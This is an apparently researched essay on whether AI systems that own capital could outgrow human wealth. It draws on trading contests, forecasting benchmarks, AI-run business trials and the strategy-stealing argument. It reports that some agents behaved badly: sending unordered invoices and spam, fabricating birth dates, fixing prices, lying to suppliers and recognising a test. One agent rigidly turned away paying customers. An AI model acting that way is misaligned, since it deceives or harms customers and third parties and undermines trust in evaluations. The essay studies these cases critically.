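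An AI system could also lose its advantage when the world changes. Easley and colleagues study investors who start with a list of possible models of the market and shift their trust toward whichever fits the results. If the true model is on the list, such an investor eventually takes all the wealth from slower learners. But if the list contains only close approximations, the investor settles on the best of them and eventually loses to a slower learner that keeps adjusting. Even with the right models on the list, an investor who has become nearly certain of one can take a long time to abandon it when conditions change. An AI system trained on decades of market data might have this problem if advanced AI changed how the economy behaves.

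### Investors who hold the whole market

People can protect their share of wealth without knowing what the AI knows. If someone accepts the market price as the true chance, each bet multiplies their wealth by exactly 1. In the model by Beygelzimer and colleagues, this investor makes no bets at all. The stock market equivalent is holding every asset in proportion to its total value, as a very broad index fund tries to do. This investor's share stays constant whatever the AI knows, because the AI's gains come from people who bet on wrong beliefs.

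Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all wealth, people who believe the probability is 50% own 9%, and people who hold the whole market own the other 90%. After about 109 bets, the AI has typically caught up with the people betting against it, and each side has 5%. The AI's share then rises toward 10% but no further, because nobody is left to take the losing side. The AI's wealth grows faster than its opponents' for as long as they keep betting, but human-controlled capital as a whole suffers only a one-time loss of at most 9% of the world's wealth. If everyone except the AI held the whole market, the AI could gain nothing by trading.

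The protection covers only trading, so the wealth of an AI owner that spent less would still grow faster than that of these investors. It also requires them to own every asset, including those missing from public indexes. When companies issue new shares, an investor who buys part of every issue will sometimes buy from sellers who know the price is too high.

### Why an edge shrinks in use

If nobody holds the whole market and people keep believing the probability is 50%, the growth gap stays at 2 points per bet. But the AI's success changes the price it pays.

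| AI share of wealth | Price of a heads ticket | AI's growth per bet | People's growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1 cents | 2.0% | −0.04% |
| 50% | 55 cents | 0.5% | −1.5% |
| 90% | 59 cents | 0.02% | −2.0% |

At first the AI's wealth grows quickly and people barely notice their losses. By the time the AI holds most of the wealth, the price is close to the true probability and the AI has little left to win. By then, people are losing 2% per bet, which gives them a strong reason to stop.

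People would lose much less if they learned from the market price. Suppose each person gives 90% weight to the price and 10% to their own belief of 50%. The growth gap is then 0.017 per bet when the AI has 1% of the wealth, but only 0.0007 when it has half. The gap shrinks because the AI's trades reveal more of what it knows as it gets richer.

These models treat each investor as too small to affect the price, so they overstate the returns of a large one. If an AI knows that a share selling for $100 is worth $101, and every $1 million it spends raises the price by one cent, it can keep buying until it has spent $100 million and the price has reached $101. It has then paid an average of about $100.50 per share, so its profit is roughly $500,000. That is 0.5% of a $100 million fund and 0.0005% of a $100 billion fund. Like the profit from reacting first, the dollar gain from a given piece of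 knowledge does not grow with the investor's wealth. Kelly noted that bets on overly generous odds make the odds less generous, and that this probably happens in stock markets too.

Rivals also copy strategies once they learn about them. The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in 2016 using 97 published ways of predicting which shares would do well. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop could mean that the patterns were partly luck. The further drop suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. Still, much of the return remained after publication, perhaps because some strategies are risky or expensive to carry out. An AI system could keep its methods secret, although rivals might find them independently, especially if they used similar models.

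An investor's edge need not disappear. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already contained all available information, nobody would pay to gather any, so prices could not contain it. Prices must stay wrong by enough to repay the cost of research. Informed investors can therefore earn a reward, but much of it may only cover their expenses. Blume and Easley mention a later model in which informed investors pay for their information and uninformed ones stay in the market.

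If AI made research cheap for everyone, smaller pricing errors would be enough to cover its cost, and the reward for research would shrink. If only one owner had cheap research, that owner would keep the difference between its costs and everyone else's. Large funds have an advantage because research costs about the same whether it guides $10 million or $10 billion. Trammell cites Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, which rose with the size of the endowment. An AI owner that started small would be at a disadvantage.

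### Inventions and better production

The limits on trading apply much less to an AI owner that invents something. A trader's extra profit comes out of other investors' wealth, so it stops when they stop betting on wrong beliefs. But an inventor creates new wealth and can keep part of it even if no one else makes a mistake. Other investors can't protect themselves from falling behind by holding the whole market, unless that market includes a share of the inventor's company.

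Suppose an AI system finds a way to make steel for $400 a tonne when every other producer needs $500. It can sell at just under $500 and keep nearly $100 on each tonne. Its customers pay slightly less, and the profit comes from using less energy and material. If rivals learn the method, competition lowers the price and the gain goes to steel buyers.

How long the profit lasts depends on what keeps rivals out. A patent typically lasts 20 years, but its owner has to publish the invention. Secrecy has no time limit and works best for processes used inside a factory, since competitors can take a product apart. Trammell and Patel note that proprietary technology makes up a growing share of companies' value, and that publicizing the details can erode this value. An AI owner that employed only its own copies would have no staff who could take its methods to a competitor, although someone could still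 steal them.

Even a very good patent gives its owner a growth advantage that shrinks over time. Suppose an AI owner's invention brings in 20% of the owner's starting wealth every year for 20 years, while all other capital earns 5%. If everyone reinvests everything, the AI owner's wealth at first grows 20 percentage points a year faster than other owners' wealth. By the end, its fortune is almost ten times as large as at the start, so the same income adds only about 2 points. When the patent expires, the ratio of the AI owner's wealth to everyone else's is 3.5 times what it was at the start, so an owner that began with 1% of all wealth would have 3.4%.

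To keep growing faster, the owner would need bigger inventions as its fortune grew. An AI system might manage this if it stayed better at research than anything people could use, and profits from each invention could pay for the computing and experiments behind the next. Human-owned companies would be looking for the same inventions with their own AI systems and, at the start, far more money. If one of them developed the steel process first, that company could patent it, and the AI owner would have to pay for a licence or find another method.

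## What AI systems have earned by trading and forecasting

If AI systems already judged investments better than people do, they should be making some profit from that skill. In public trading contests, most language models have lost money. AI systems built for forecasting now predict events about as well as the best people, and some of their owners report very large gains on small sums. There is much less evidence that any of these systems can beat the market with a large fund.

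### Trading contests with real money

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. In the first season, from 18 October to 4 November 2025, it gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. All six received the same instructions and market data, without any news, and could take positions worth up to 20 times their stake. A Chinese review of the contest, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives the results:

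| Model | Return over 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together the accounts lost 28%. The contest had no benchmark, such as an account that simply held bitcoin, so it's unclear how much of the loss was due to the market. Trading costs explain part of the difference between the accounts' results. Gemini made 238 trades and paid fees on each, while Qwen made 43. Luck probably explains a lot of the difference too. The blog post *Zero alpha* notes that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money around 27 October, and argues that random trading could easily have done the same. Most of those gains were gone a week later.

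The next round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares under four sets of rules: one with no extra limits, one with strict limits on losses, one that let models see their rivals' results, and one that allowed high leverage. Nof1 put $10,000 into each of the 32 accounts. Six accounts made a profit, and the combined $320,000 fell by about a third. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across all four sets of rules. It made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen, the winner a month earlier, made 1,418 under the same rules.

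Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, said in an article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves." He thinks models are good at research but give signals the wrong weight, so they mistime trades, bet the wrong amounts and trade too often. As of late November 2026, Nof1 had still not started its second full season.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests of this kind. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every contest is roughly what luck would produce. If eight models each had a 6-in-32 chance of a profit, like the accounts in Nof1's second round, and their results were independent, at least one would make money about 80% of the time.

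Betting on events has gone no better for general-purpose models. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six of them $10,000 each to bet on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if something happens, such as a temperature record or an award. The models could search the web and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days from 12 January 2026. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Together they lost about $14,400 over 2,916 trades, or roughly $5 a trade.

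The gap between buying and selling prices on such exchanges is often 2 to 5 cents. Someone who buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 loses 4% even if nothing has changed. An agent that did this with half its account every week would lose 15% in eight weeks. Bad predictions also contributed to the losses. Grok 4.1 Fast traded the least but lost the most, and only 15% of its settled bets paid off.

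The same six models did much better on Polymarket, another exchange, where they could search for any bet. They lost an average of 1.1% there in four weeks, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had chosen their bets better or Polymarket's prices were more favourable. One of the six models avoided losses by never trading.

Newer models have since overtaken all the ones used in these contests. The contests also gave the models less data and slower trading than a good hedge fund has, and Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside one. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk expects that when AI trading strategies start to work, outsiders won't hear about it for a while. Public contests therefore probably understate what the best private systems can do.

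### How long a record must be

Suppose an AI fund beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year. If the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 15 points a year, which is about as variable as the stock market itself, the fund could easily be 28 points behind in one year and 32 points ahead in another. Averaging over more years reduces the noise, but slowly, because the uncertainty falls only with the square root of the time. The number of years needed to detect the edge is about

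T = 7.84 × (s ÷ e)²

where s is the yearly standard deviation of the difference and e is the edge. The number 7.84 comes from two common requirements. A fund with no edge should fail the test 95% of the time, and a fund with a real one should pass it 80% of the time.

| Yearly variation of the difference from the market | Years to detect a 2-point edge | Time to detect a 20-point edge |
|---|---|---|
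| 2 points (a portfolio close to an index) | 8 | 1 month |
| 5 points | 49 | 6 months |
| 15 points | 441 | 4.4 years |

AI-controlled capital with a lasting edge of 2 percentage points a year could grow from 1% to half of all wealth in 230 years. If a fund's annual returns vary by 15 points, its record alone would not be likely to reveal that edge by then.

Investigators could learn faster by combining the records of many funds. A hundred funds whose luck was independent would provide as much evidence in 4.4 years as one fund would in 441 years. But copies of one model tend to make the same bets, in which case a hundred records would provide little more evidence than one.

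The first season of Alpha Arena was far too short by this standard. It lasted 17 days, and the six models' returns had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. With that much variation, a model would have needed an edge of nearly 100 points over that period to have a good chance of passing the test.

Agents that make many separate bets can show their skill sooner. Distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing takes about 200 independent bets at even odds, or nearly 20,000 if they are right 51% of the time.

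### Tests on past prices

Researchers can get a long record immediately by testing a strategy on old prices, but a language model's training data may include what happened next. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has been trained on accounts of the crash and the recovery. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) describes attempts to reduce it, such as hiding company names, and argues that live trading is a more faithful test.

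Another remedy is to test a model only on prices from after its training. *StockBench* (2025) did this over four months in which buying and holding the shares earned 0.4%. Most models did better, and several earned more than 2%. All the models also had smaller falls along the way than the 15.2% fall from buying and holding. But a lead of 2 points over four months is weak evidence of skill, because luck would typically move the result by about 3 points even if the difference from the benchmark varied by only 5 points a year. The smaller falls could be because the models kept some of their money in cash.

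*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a live test in which AI agents were often profitable and often beat buying and holding. The results depended heavily on the agent's design and the market it traded in. Changing the model could also matter. One trading program lost 38.7% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. No model or program was best across all the assets.

The most impressive long record comes from an older kind of AI. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues built an "AI analyst" that used public information to adjust the portfolios of more than 3,300 US mutual funds every three months. From 1990 to 2020, 93% of the adjusted portfolios beat the human managers' original portfolios (Fortune, 2025). The result looked so good that the researchers spent a year looking for a mistake, but they found none (Walsh, 2025).

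Lookahead bias of the usual kind is not a problem here. The analyst was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the researchers retrained it each year on a growing set of past data, so it had not read about later events. Thirty years of data on thousands of funds also make luck a less likely explanation for the results, although many funds own the same shares.

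Still, the 93% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Most actively managed funds lag the market, so an AI can beat their managers without beating an index fund. The trades were also hypothetical. No fund manager had this program in 1990, and the gains would have shrunk if many had used it.

Funds that actually used AI did worse over part of the same period. Alpha Architect (2024) cites an index of AI hedge funds that returned 115% (about 8.9% a year) from January 2011 to January 2020, while the S&P 500 returned 210% (13.4% a year) and a world share index 133% (9.9% a year). Hedge funds charge high fees and often take less risk than the stock market, so the shortfall doesn't prove that their AI picked poor investments, but it does show that owning an AI fund didn't bring investors a growing share of wealth in those years.

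### Forecasting questions and market prices

Forecasting tests avoid lookahead bias because nobody knows the answers yet, as Epoch AI points out. They also contain many separate questions, so luck affects the results less.

One of the main tests is ForecastBench. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from Cassi AI even ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The human forecasts dated from 2024, however, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems had kept improving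 while the human score stood still. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a newer contest, in which ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus competed in the same season as a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and the summer lead was far too small to rule out luck. Professionals still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that specialized AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

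An investor who only agrees with the market price gains nothing by trading, so matching the best human forecasters is not enough to make money. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entries with market prices that the entrants could see. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once the paper allowed for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters had received a price that was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as significantly better than the market if it had been the only one tested.

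Much of a good score can come from the market price. The benchmark's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance their own judgement made the forecasts worse. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) similarly finds that leading models added little to the price and that two years of progress had not changed this, although superforecasters added considerably more in the one round available.

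An investor can also be right about a company and make no money. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. Such a prediction helps an investor only when the share price doesn't already reflect it.

Some specialized AI systems seem to have found mispriced assets. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), one startup founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them. But a gambler betting at fair odds would have at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, so luck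 is an unlikely explanation for the first result unless a very large number of people tried.

Another seven months at the same rate would have turned the $2 million into more than $110 billion. The founder said this was impossible. His AI had already made the easiest profits on Kalshi, and other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Market theory predicts that a trading edge will shrink in this way. The $2 million could still matter to an AI owner that started with almost nothing, because it pays for a lot of computing, but it is only about 0.0000004% of the world's wealth.

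### Agents in people's own accounts

Brokers have started to offer AI trading to ordinary customers despite the poor contest results. In May 2026, Azhang said that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade was "not a thing yet". The US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents that month, and more than 150,000 had opened accounts for them by late September. Robinhood then announced built-in agents that can analyse the market, build strategies and trade around the clock (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that millions of users will be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

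Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or do worse than the market. An agent could therefore improve on its customer's own trading and still earn less than an index fund. It could also reduce the customer's returns by trading more often.

The number of accounts doesn't indicate their returns, and even a published average would be hard to interpret, because customers who want an agent may take more risk than others and they tell the agent what to aim for. A broker could measure the agents' effect much more clearly by offering them to a randomly chosen half of the customers who asked for one, then comparing the two groups' returns after fees.

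Most of what these agents earn goes to people. Nof1's stakes, the mutual funds in the Stanford study and the balances at Robinhood are all human-controlled capital, so people will benefit first if the agents start to beat the market. Good forecasts are already cheap. One from the startup FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8. Trading skill would make AI-controlled capital grow faster than human-controlled capital only if the AI controlling it had a better system than people can buy or build, or used the same system better.

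## What AI agents have earned by running businesses

An AI owner could also build wealth by running businesses and putting the profits into new ones. To do this without people, it would have to choose something to sell, find customers, deliver their orders, collect the money and make a profit after paying for its own computing. Several groups have given AI agents money and let them try. Agents have made large profits in a simulated business and some profit in office shops, but most agents that had to find customers among the general public have lost money.

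### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven leading models each got $300, a Mac mini and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each agent also had a bank account, an email address, web browsing tools and an account with the payment company Stripe, so it could start selling at once.

No customer paid any of the agents, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents' combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and running the models cost about $2,800 more. The total was nearly $3,200, or about $150 a day for each agent. An agent that had to pay for its own computing would have used up its $300 in two days.

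Two of the agents relied on mass email. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs and collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News, where one job seeker complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for problems. When email providers limited its messages, it started sending invoices, because Stripe would email those to the recipients. It sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they had not ordered and it had not done. Grok sent another $81 worth. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices and halted both agents.

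Almost all of the other agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no reply. The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total, so even a good product would probably have sold nothing.

The trial is weak evidence about what agents could earn with more time. Few people could start a business and make a sale within three days, and Bottleneck Labs had no human group for comparison. It also ran each model only once. Even if every agent had a one-in-five chance of making a sale, all seven would fail about a fifth of the time.

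### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, started a larger trial on 30 November 2026. The company's *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses, five from each of three newer models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages, and every sale came through Google Ads.

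| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Each of the 15 businesses started with $1,000, and all of them lost money. Their combined loss was $2,742, or 18% of the starting capital, excluding computing costs. Astra came first among the three models because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising and applying a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

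Fable's businesses sold things such as energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes. They took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711 and brought in 41 cents for each dollar spent. Only 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover that spending, though not the cost of computing or of filling the extra orders. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from weak selling, which a better model might fix. New businesses also often spend more to attract their first customers than those customers spend, and the 77-hour trial was too short to tell whether the customers would have come back.

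### Office shops and a store on the street

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

For the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database and better tools for tracking stock and searching the web, and added helper agents, one of which acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that weekly losses largely disappeared as this phase went on.

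This is the best evidence so far that an agent can run a real shop at a profit. However, Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it's unclear which helped more. The shop also had ready customers in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic, rather than the agent, decided to open the new locations. An agent compounding its wealth alone would have to decide where to invest its profits.

Office shops also depend on people for physical work. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents could ask its staff to restock the machines for a fee. Customers sometimes took advantage of such agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded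 it to give away everything it had.

Andon Labs has also opened a public shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The podcast episode *World's first AI store manager* describes how an AI agent named Luna received $100,000, signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired staff. Slashdot relayed that by September 2026 the shop was losing money fast and a visitor had found no customers there. Luna also had trouble with memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written.

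A café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona, had a more promising start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks. Many people will visit an AI café once out of curiosity, so early sales are weak evidence of whether the café can keep paying its rent and wages.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models by having them repeatedly run a simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well they could acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops, from which they rarely recovered. Running out of memory did not seem to cause these failures.

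The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The model pays $2 a day for the machine's location and has to deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who may try to cheat it. Its score is the money in its account at the end of the year. The table shows averages over five or six runs and lists earlier models first.

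| Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, and GPT-6 Astra held the record in late September 2026. That record is still below what a strong human strategy could reach, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* puts at about $63,000, citing an estimate by Andon Labs rather than an actual person's score.

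Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognized that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would do in a business it didn't treat as a test.

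Running GPT-6 Astra for the simulated year costs $810, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Subtracting this leaves $14,705, so the original $500 grows by about 2,840%. GPT-6 Sol costs only $104 to run and ends with almost as much, $14,324.

These rates are so high because $500 is tiny compared with what the machine can earn. The agent gets a machine in a good location for $2 a day, and it can't open a second machine. If Astra made the same profit from its one machine every year, its wealth would grow by 97% in the second year, 49% in the third and 11% in the tenth. To keep growing quickly, it would need more machines in equally good places and, outside the simulation, people to restock them.

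Competition would also reduce its profits. When Andon Labs put three models' vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 instead of $14,428. Some agents tried to avoid competing. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against other models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

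Part of the simulated profit comes from dishonesty that might not stay profitable for long in a real business. When Opus 5.5 told one supplier what it had paid another, it understated the prices by about a fifth. In a different run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. Real suppliers talk to one another and can refuse to deal with a customer who lies. GPT-6 Astra set the record without lying, so an agent doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well.

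### Doing paid projects

AI models have improved much faster at doing work that a client has already ordered. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests them on real freelance projects such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the index contains 240 projects, which are worth more than $140,000 in total and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

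When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.2% for Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the early rise came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticized the work before delivery.

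A rough calculation suggests that this improvement could turn a loss into a profit. Suppose an agent attempts all 240 projects, spends $150 of computing on each (the limit the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5), and gets paid only when its work matches the professional's. If it is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, the results are:

| Success rate | Cost of computing | Income | Profit |
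|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $36,000 | $22,000 | −$14,000 |
| 25.7% (break-even) | $36,000 | $36,000 | $0 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $36,000 | $58,000 | $22,000 |

Fable 5.2 would earn 61% on the money it spent. If it could reinvest everything in a new set of projects each month, its capital would grow almost 300-fold in a year. By then it would need about 70,000 new projects a month, and other people would be renting the same model and offering lower prices.

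The calculation also leaves out the work of finding clients. Projects in the index come with written instructions, input files and a price, and the median project is about 11.5 hours of work for $200, according to Scale AI. An agent running a business would have to persuade someone to hire it, work out what they wanted and agree on a price. About three in five clients would get work worse than a professional's, and many would leave bad reviews. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) likewise argue that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

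Fable 5.2 has by far the highest of these scores on the Remote Labor Index, yet all five of its businesses lost money. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

### Skill, identity and trust

Many of the failures so far seem to come from a lack of skill. Agents advertised badly, forgot their own rules, gave goods away or stopped working. The later results from Project Vend and Vending-Bench suggest that better models and tools can fix much of this, which would help human owners as well as AI owners.

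AI agents lack an identity, and more skill would not give them one. In Andon Labs' 15-business trial, GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon made up birth dates twice and carried on. A human owner could truthfully enter a birth date in a few seconds, but a form that asks for one can stop an honest agent and let a dishonest one through, at least until somebody checks.

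Payment access caused less trouble because Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs had given every agent a bank account and a way to take card payments. An AI system with no human backer would have to get these itself, and the law might not let it own the money. The email limits in Bottleneck Labs' trial apply to humans too, since providers also block people who send that much spam.

Trust takes time to earn, even for an agent that behaves well. Customers have little reason to pay a seller with no reviews, while an established company can use the same agent under a name they already know. An AI owner might get around both this lack of trust and identity checks by paying a person or company to act for it. If that intermediary took a tenth of the profits, a 20% return would fall to 18%, and AI-controlled capital would grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than human-controlled capital in the same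 business.

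## Whether people can copy any strategy an AI uses

An AI that owns capital and has a better way of making money pulls ahead only until other owners adopt the same method. The most general argument that human-controlled capital would keep pace extends this reasoning to every source of growth. If people start with most of the wealth and can do whatever an AI does, they should also end up with most of it, even if nobody knows in advance which strategies will work.

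### Ninety-nine groups against one

Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor considered a game in which many players each choose an action and then share a fixed total. The rules treat all players alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap winnings. The winnings may depend on facts that nobody knows, such as where the best resources are.

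Suppose an AI coalition controls 1% of the players and a human coalition controls the other 99%. The human players form 99 groups, each as large as the AI's, and each group chooses its actions the same way the AI does. The rules are the same for all 100 groups, so each group expects the same winnings, and people expect 99% of the total whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. The human groups don't have to coordinate with one another, so people don't need to be better organized than the AI.

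The guarantee is weaker for a smaller majority. A coalition with 65% of the players can form only one group as large as its rival's 35%, so the theorem guarantees it only half the total. A commenter on Taylor's post said that in some games, coalitions just short of two thirds can't get more than half. The guarantee therefore protects people best while the AI share is small.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the idea with a hedge fund that has $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the competitor tripled its money every year while the fund doubled its own, the competitor would be richer by the sixth year. To prevent this, the fund splits its remaining $900,000 into nine funds that each invest the way the competitor does. All ten funds have the same expected growth, so the original owner keeps about 90% of the total.

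Splitting up also removes the AI's advantage of being small. Some opportunities, such as reacting first in stock markets, offer profits that are large only relative to a small fortune. If 99 human groups pursue the same opportunity as the AI, the AI and each group can expect 1% of the profit.

The proof assumes that people know the AI's method. Taylor also pointed out that whether an action is good depends on the circumstances. An AI that owns land beside a river might profit from building a dam, but someone who owns a desert can't do the same. They would have to copy the AI's method for deciding what to build on a given piece of land, and Taylor left open how anyone could do that.

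### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano turned Taylor's result into a claim about the real world, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". (The name comes from game theory and involves no theft. A player reasons that a rival can't have a sure way to win if the player could have used the same strategy first.)

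Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Shares worth $1 billion are much more flexible than a factory that can only make paper clips. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI might have a fixed goal. An AI that wanted paper clips would eventually have to turn its wealth into paper clips, but doing so wouldn't make it richer, so people could skip that step and copy only the way it gathered resources. Christiano thinks this is the easiest part to copy, since an AI working for people could do exactly the same things and have the money paid into a different account.

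Christiano wrote that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to use as a starting point. Readers who answered a poll attached to his post were more doubtful. The 23 respondents put the chance that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on at between 5% and 75%, with a median of 28%. People who read an AI safety forum may worry more than most, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the assumption holds.

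### Making money without oversight

Davidson makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people into handing the economy over to AI. Davidson agrees that AI will do the work, but sees no reason competition would also make AI the owner of the capital. A person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without supervision, and it would then earn the same return as an AI that invests for itself.

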